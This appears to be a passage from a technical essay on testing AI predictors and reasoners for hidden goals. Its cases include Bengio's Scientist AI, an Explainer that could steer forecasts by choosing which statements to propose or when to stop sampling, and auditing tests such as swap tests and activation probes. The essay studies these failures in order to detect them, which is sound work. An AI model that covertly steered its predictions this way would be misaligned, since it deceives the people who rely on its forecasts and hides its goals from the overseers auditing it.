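Sometimes no prediction is consistent with its own effects. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) describes a forecast of Covid-19 cases. If the forecast puts the probability of many cases above one half, the government imposes social distancing and there are few cases. Otherwise the government does nothing and there are many. Every forecast is therefore wrong, and Bengio and colleagues would choose the least inaccurate one. Boeken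 and colleagues instead ask for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. Both can be correct, because the forecasts affect the number of cases only through the government's decision.

However, the forecasts still influence that decision, and Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores don't guarantee honest answers even here. One of their solutions rewards the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, plus a suitably scaled proper score. This makes honesty the best policy under certain conditions, but it also gives the forecaster a stake in the outcome, which the designers of a disinterested predictor want to avoid. Their other solution bases the reward on an estimate of the gap between the forecast and the probabilities it produced. The bank forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would then all receive the same average reward, so the forecaster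 would have no reason to start or prevent a run.

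## Running the tests on trained predictors and reasoning models

An exact calculation produced the optimal policy in the hidden-fact example, but a real reasoner gets its policy from training. Nobody has written that policy down, so a tester must infer it from the system's recorded choices or from the network's internals. The choices are noisy, so the same system may stop after a single "yes" on one run and continue on the next. Developers usually stop training a system before they release it, which freezes its policy. The reward that shaped the policy may differ from the one the designers wrote down, because of a bug or a gap in the grading, and training may never have come close to maximising either reward.

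Most of the tests still work, but they need different kinds of access.

| Test | What the tester needs | A worrying result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagram | An accurate account of how training calculated the reward | A path from the choice of computations, through the outside world, to the reward |
| Changing a mechanism | The ability to retrain the system or tell it about the change | The policy adapts to how people react to its answers |
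| MEG | A record of choices and a way to simulate other policies | A goal about which answer it gives predicts the choices well |
| Swap test | Matched questions with "yes" and "no" exchanged | The system stops sooner when the evidence favours one answer |
| Offer of false confidence | Control over some of the system's evidence | The system gives up accuracy to feel sure |
| Reading internal states | The network's weights and activations | The internal states encode a plan that the stated reasoning omits |

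Because of the noise, the swap test must be statistical. Suppose a system stops after a single "yes" 30 per cent of the time and after a single "no" 20 per cent of the time. A tester needs about 150 cases of each kind before that gap reaches two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance. A tester would detect the steering forecaster within a handful of questions, because it always stops after a first "yes" and never after a first "no".

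A network with fixed weights fails the mechanism test for the same reason a finished table of stopping rules does. But a tester can state a new penalty for computing in a language model's prompt, and the model may then stop sooner without retraining. Whether this counts as adapting depends on whether the modeller treats the penalty as a mechanism or an observation, as with the notice that shows the penalty before each question.

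A tester can easily offer false confidence to a system that uses software tools by adding a checking tool that always reports "verified", even for obvious errors. A reasoner whose goal is to be right should stop relying on the tool after seeing it approve a few errors. If the system keeps calling the tool and then answers with high confidence, it resembles the reasoner that takes the drug, although it may just not have noticed that the tool is useless.

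### The Scientist AI's Predictor and Explainer

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" as a safer alternative to AI agents. It would combine a world model, which generates theories to explain data, with an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues developed the design in the 2026 paper that defines consequence invariance. They have set out requirements but not a finished system, so for now we can only use tests that work from a description.

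The main component, the Predictor, is a neural network that estimates the probability of a statement given a context. Its training data separate facts from claims. If a web page says that a company made a profit, the data record that the page made this claim on a certain date, and the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true. Only direct measurements, proofs and the outputs of executed programs are recorded as facts. Because human text reflects human goals, the Predictor is meant to explain why people write what they do instead of learning to write like them.

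The second component, the Explainer, proposes a few other statements that bear on the question. The Predictor estimates how likely each statement is to be true and how the answer would depend on it, and the system takes an average weighted by these probabilities. Suppose the question is whether the company made a profit, and the Explainer proposes "the company lost its largest customer". The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 30 per cent, and puts the chance of a profit at 20 per cent if it is true and 70 per cent if it is false. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.55.

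The Explainer is a computation-selection policy because it selects which lines of reasoning the system follows before answering. Bengio and colleagues describe it as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth.

This choice can change the average because real networks' probabilities are not perfectly coherent. If they were, every statement would lead to the same 55 per cent. Suppose the Predictor gives a 40 per cent chance that the company won a government contract, with an 80 per cent chance of a profit if it did and 50 per cent if it didn't. Averaging over whether it won the contract gives 62 per cent. An Explainer that favoured "profit" could therefore raise the average by proposing the contract and leaving out the customer, even though every number would still come from the Predictor.

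The number of samples also matters, because letting early draws determine it can bias the estimates. The system estimates its averages by drawing truth values at random, so one draw about the lost customer gives an estimate of 70 per cent with probability 0.7 and 20 per cent with probability 0.3. Suppose the system stops if the first draw gives 70 per cent, and otherwise draws again and averages the two. Its estimates then average about 60 per cent instead of 55. The rule that honest beliefs must average to the prior doesn't prevent this, because it applies to beliefs updated on evidence, and these estimates are noisy readings of a belief that hasn't changed. Fixing the number of draws in advance would remove the bias.

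### What the Explainer's training rewards

Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer a trained model but don't specify its training objective. The closest they come is a rule that success for any learned component that selects tool calls should mean only an improvement in the Predictor's training objective. That objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from those of an ideal Bayesian reasoner with the same data. If the same rule applies to the Explainer, its reward is based on the accuracy of beliefs.

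The causal diagram then has no path from the Explainer's choices through the outside world to its reward, because the dataset is fixed before training begins. The effects of released predictions can enter only a later dataset, as ordinary records. Under the design, developers also may not choose between saved versions of the Predictor based on how well each did after release. This prevents the kind of selection that led the learners studied by Krueger and colleagues to exploit their influence on future data.

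Tool use is harder to contain. The training data include records of past tool calls, so the system can learn what each call tends to reveal. A selector rewarded only for accuracy could therefore learn to prefer queries like the one that leads a finance department to adjust its accounts, even if the selector has no goal involving the accounts.

An auditor could test the Explainer directly, because the system can return the proposed statements along with its answer. Over many questions, the auditor would replace those statements with other relevant ones chosen at random. The Explainer would be steering if its own choices raised the probability of "profit" more often than they lowered it, and lowered it more often than they raised it when the question was about a loss.

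### Whether a goal could arise anyway

Training for accuracy might still produce an inner optimiser, meaning a process inside the network that pursues a goal nobody specified. Bengio and colleagues reply with a bound on the outcome of training:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

A Predictor is dangerous if releasing its answers, after a safety filter has checked them, raises the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. Before training starts, the share of Predictors that are dangerous is at most R at any level of training loss, and training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that a trained Predictor is dangerous would be at most one in a million.

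They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot whose every reply must pass the filter. To harm 100 healthy users gradually, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of Predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 Predictors would make all 10,000.

That figure depends entirely on the errors being independent, an assumption Bengio and colleagues use only as an illustration. If a single flaw, such as underrating slow psychological harm, caused all 10,000 errors, the share could be as high as 1 in 100. An inner optimiser would be a common cause of this kind. They answer that, whatever causes the errors, a pattern that sustains harm has to be highly structured, and training provides no signal that would lead to such a pattern. A hidden goal would also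 have to appear in the stated explanations or produce errors that the training objective penalises.

The geometric argument for a small R fails if the harmful errors lie in directions that the training objective barely penalises. The network might also hold beliefs that it never states, and could in principle give coherent explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. Nobody can calculate R or C in practice, but researchers could train many Predictors from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones at similar levels of loss. This search could refute the claim that R is small if it found many dangerous Predictors, but it could not prove the claim.

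The bound also doesn't cover mild steering. An Explainer that nudged forecasts towards "profit" might never cause enough harm to make the Predictor count as dangerous. It might not raise the loss much either, since the steering forecaster lost very little net value.

Critics outside the project worry that selecting for accuracy could create an agent, if seeking information in a goal-directed way improves predictions. This concern applies most directly to the Explainer, which is designed to search. Another common criticism is that a system can't learn what causes what from passive data, so one that runs no experiments will fall behind systems that do. The data can include experiments that people have already run, which partly answers this criticism. Bengio and colleagues also allow surrounding software to gather information under explicit rules, but their guarantee covers only the Predictor,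 so the safety of that software is a separate problem.

A further criticism is that even a predictor without hidden goals might answer a question about how to cure cancer with an accurate plan that involves building a dangerous agent. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Bengio acknowledged that people want agents with goals and are building them. He suggested that a predictor without goals could serve in the short term as a better monitor for those agents.

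### Training a language model to think less

Language models can already ration their own reasoning. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, trained two small models to do so, with a reward based on the value of computation. A model writes out its reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and then answers. The reward for a piece of reasoning is

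ln P(correct answer, given the question and the reasoning) − ln P(correct answer, given the question alone) − 0.1 × number of tokens

For each question, the model generated four pieces of reasoning. The researchers kept those with above-average rewards for that question and trained the original model on them. They did this five times, building up to 4,096 questions about science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

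The middle term is the same for all four pieces, so it doesn't affect the comparison, which leaves the logarithmic score minus a penalty for length. The researchers calculate the score from the recorded answer, not from the model's confidence. Reasoning that made the model sure of a wrong answer would lower the reward, so training doesn't favour false confidence. The reward therefore measures how well a belief matches the answer key, and nothing the model writes can change the key or earn reward through an effect on the world.

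De Sabbata and colleagues compared the result with STaR, an earlier training method that keeps reasoning of any length if it leads to a correct answer.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3B, priced reasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 8B, priced reasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

The models trained with a length penalty also varied how much they wrote. The smaller one used up to 50 per cent fewer tokens on questions that the original model could answer without any reasoning. A model that weighed the benefit of more reasoning against the penalty would do this, but a cruder rule could produce much of the same pattern. The original model did badly without reasoning mainly on arithmetic and logic, so a model that simply wrote more on those subjects would also tend to write more on the harder questions.

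The written reward doesn't describe the trained policy very well. A model that would otherwise guess blindly among four options can gain at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, by becoming certain. At 0.1 per token, the penalty exceeds that gain after about 14 tokens. Some questions offer larger gains because they have more possible answers, but averages of 146 and 171 tokens still look far from optimal at this penalty. This is probably because training compared only four samples in the model's existing style, so it could shorten the reasoning gradually but had no examples of the very short reasoning that would be optimal. An observer who assumed that the models were optimal would infer a much lower penalty than the one the researchers set.

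### A controller with instructions but no reward

In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) built a larger system at Meta in which one language model, the controller, decides what other copies of the model should work on. The controller works in four-stage cycles. It reviews the workers' output, lists possible next steps, compares them with the remaining budget, and then sends out instructions or submits an answer. The listing stage doesn't include the budget, so that the controller can suggest steps that would use a lot of it.

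Each cycle uses at least four model calls before any worker starts, so a controller that uses four workers per cycle uses at least half of its budget to decide what to do. For comparison, Dahal and colleagues gave a simpler controller the same workers and budget, and had it choose each action in a single call after reading the full history.

With 100 calls for reasoning problems and 1,200 for programming, the four-stage controller scored higher than the simpler one in all 12 comparisons, which covered three models and four benchmarks. In the programming benchmark, the system must rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. The four-stage controller had its largest lead there with GPT-5.5, passing 71.5 per cent of the hidden tests compared with 63.7 per cent for the simpler controller. Its overhead lowered its scores at smaller budgets. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls, it scored 56.6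 per cent and the simpler controller scored 62.7 per cent. With 1,200 calls, it led by 67.2 per cent to 65.3 per cent.

Some of the four-stage controller's advantage may come from making more calls. With GPT-5.5, the simpler controller used only 18 per cent of the 1,200 calls it was allowed, whereas the four-stage one used nearly its whole allowance with every model. But with Opus 4.8, the simpler controller doubled its calls as its budget grew and gained less than three points. The experiment changed the stages, the memory and the summary of progress at once, so it can't show which of them helped.

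Nobody trained the controller for this job, so it has no reward for doing it, and its goal comes from its instructions. On the reasoning problems, its instructions are to value each step by how much closer it brings the system to a correct answer in the right format. It should stop only when it is confident enough in an answer to submit it as the run's result and more work is unlikely to help much. The budget limits the number of calls, but the controller gets no credit for leaving some unused.

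On the programming tasks, the instructions tell the controller to value steps by how many tests the program is likely to pass, and say that ugly or hardcoded solutions are acceptable if they pass. Workers edit shared files and run commands, and two working at once can destroy each other's code. The causal diagram therefore also has a path from the choice of computations to the score through the state of those files. This gives the controller a control incentive on the files, which it lacks on the reasoning problems because workers there only return text. The files are inside a sealed test environment, but the same controller could direct workers with access to a company's accounts.

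The mechanism test would be easy to run on this system, because changing its goal only requires editing the instructions. If the controller then chose different computations to suit the new goal, the goal would belong at least partly to whoever wrote the instructions.

The evidence on the controller's beliefs is mixed. Dahal and colleagues measured how often it rated a correct solution above an incorrect one, where chance gives 0.5. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on mathematical proofs, the controller scored 0.88, compared with 0.55 for the workers' own confidence ratings. But on chess problems the four-stage controller did worse than the simpler one, and a preliminary look at the records suggested that further checking had unsettled answers that were already right. A Bayesian reasoner never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence, so a system that reliably does worse after more checking isn't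 handling the evidence as the optimal policy would.

### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system may fail in this way because it lacks the ability to do better or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. To distinguish between the two, Everitt and colleagues designed a measure of the share of its capability that a system uses. They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall.

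In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure any block as often as it likes, but each reading has a random error of about 10 per cent. Averaging four readings halves the error and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter, so each further reading helps less. The task closely resembles the hidden-fact example because the model must decide how much evidence to collect before it acts.

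The researchers estimated a model's capability by first asking it only to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. With three blocks, a random pair has an average height of 15 centimetres and the best pair 16.25. If the simulated builder averages 16.1 and the model averages 15.9, the model gains 0.9 centimetres over a random pair out of a possible 1.1, so it uses 82 per cent of its capability.

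Another task tested willingness to think. The model received the heights of five blocks and had to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height. This problem is NP-complete in general, but five blocks allow only 15 divisions. The researchers separately tested how many divisions each model could think of, how accurately it could evaluate them and how well it could pick the best. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers. One action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant text sometimes interrupted the model.

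Most models did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. They often measured blocks fewer times as part of a larger task than when measuring was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. Prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat.

A low score doesn't necessarily mean a weak goal. The task doesn't penalize measurements, but a model trained to keep its work short might act as if it did. It could then pursue "a tall tower with little effort" perfectly and still score badly for "a tall tower". The number of measurements is also an imperfect sign of effort, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating an action. All eight models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The researchers also tried reasoning models, but these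 often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

### Looking inside an agent

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* adds evidence from a network's internals. The researchers ran GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, through 300 text mazes ten times each and compared every move with the best available one. The model chose an optimal move 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest.

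They then rotated, reflected and transposed the mazes, and exchanged the start with the goal. These changes leave a maze equally difficult, so they work like the swap test. The model passed, with no significant difference in any measure. But it failed a subtler version, in which the researchers built mazes with two equally short routes and put a useless key on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs, where an indifferent agent would take each route about half the time. Testing only rotations and reflections would have missed this preference. The model also reached the goal slightly less often than in the same mazes without a key. The researchers suspect it learned an association in training, since keys usually bring progress in games.

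To look for beliefs, they trained a small separate network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activations. It identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58 per cent were right in the reconstructed one, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a weak goal. Some agreement would arise by chance, since there are only four possible moves and often more than one is good. Across all moves, the real maze predicted the model's choices slightly better than the reconstruction did, so the reconstruction is at best a rough approximation of whatever guides the model.

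The researchers could also partly read the model's plans. A decoder predicted the model's next move correctly 42 per cent of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66 per cent of the time afterwards. The layout of the maze, however, became harder to recover over the same period. The best decoder predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7 per cent of the time, though random guessing would be right about 0.1 per cent of the time.

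Being able to read information from a network doesn't show that the network uses it. When the researchers replaced activations with ones from an altered maze, the model's moves changed only if they replaced them in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Replacing a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect.

The model could see the whole maze throughout, so it never had to decide what to find out before it moved. The researchers chose this setting because language-model agents, including the most advanced ones they tried, did badly when part of a maze was hidden and often retraced their steps for no reason. Poor ability would then have been hard to tell apart from a weak goal.
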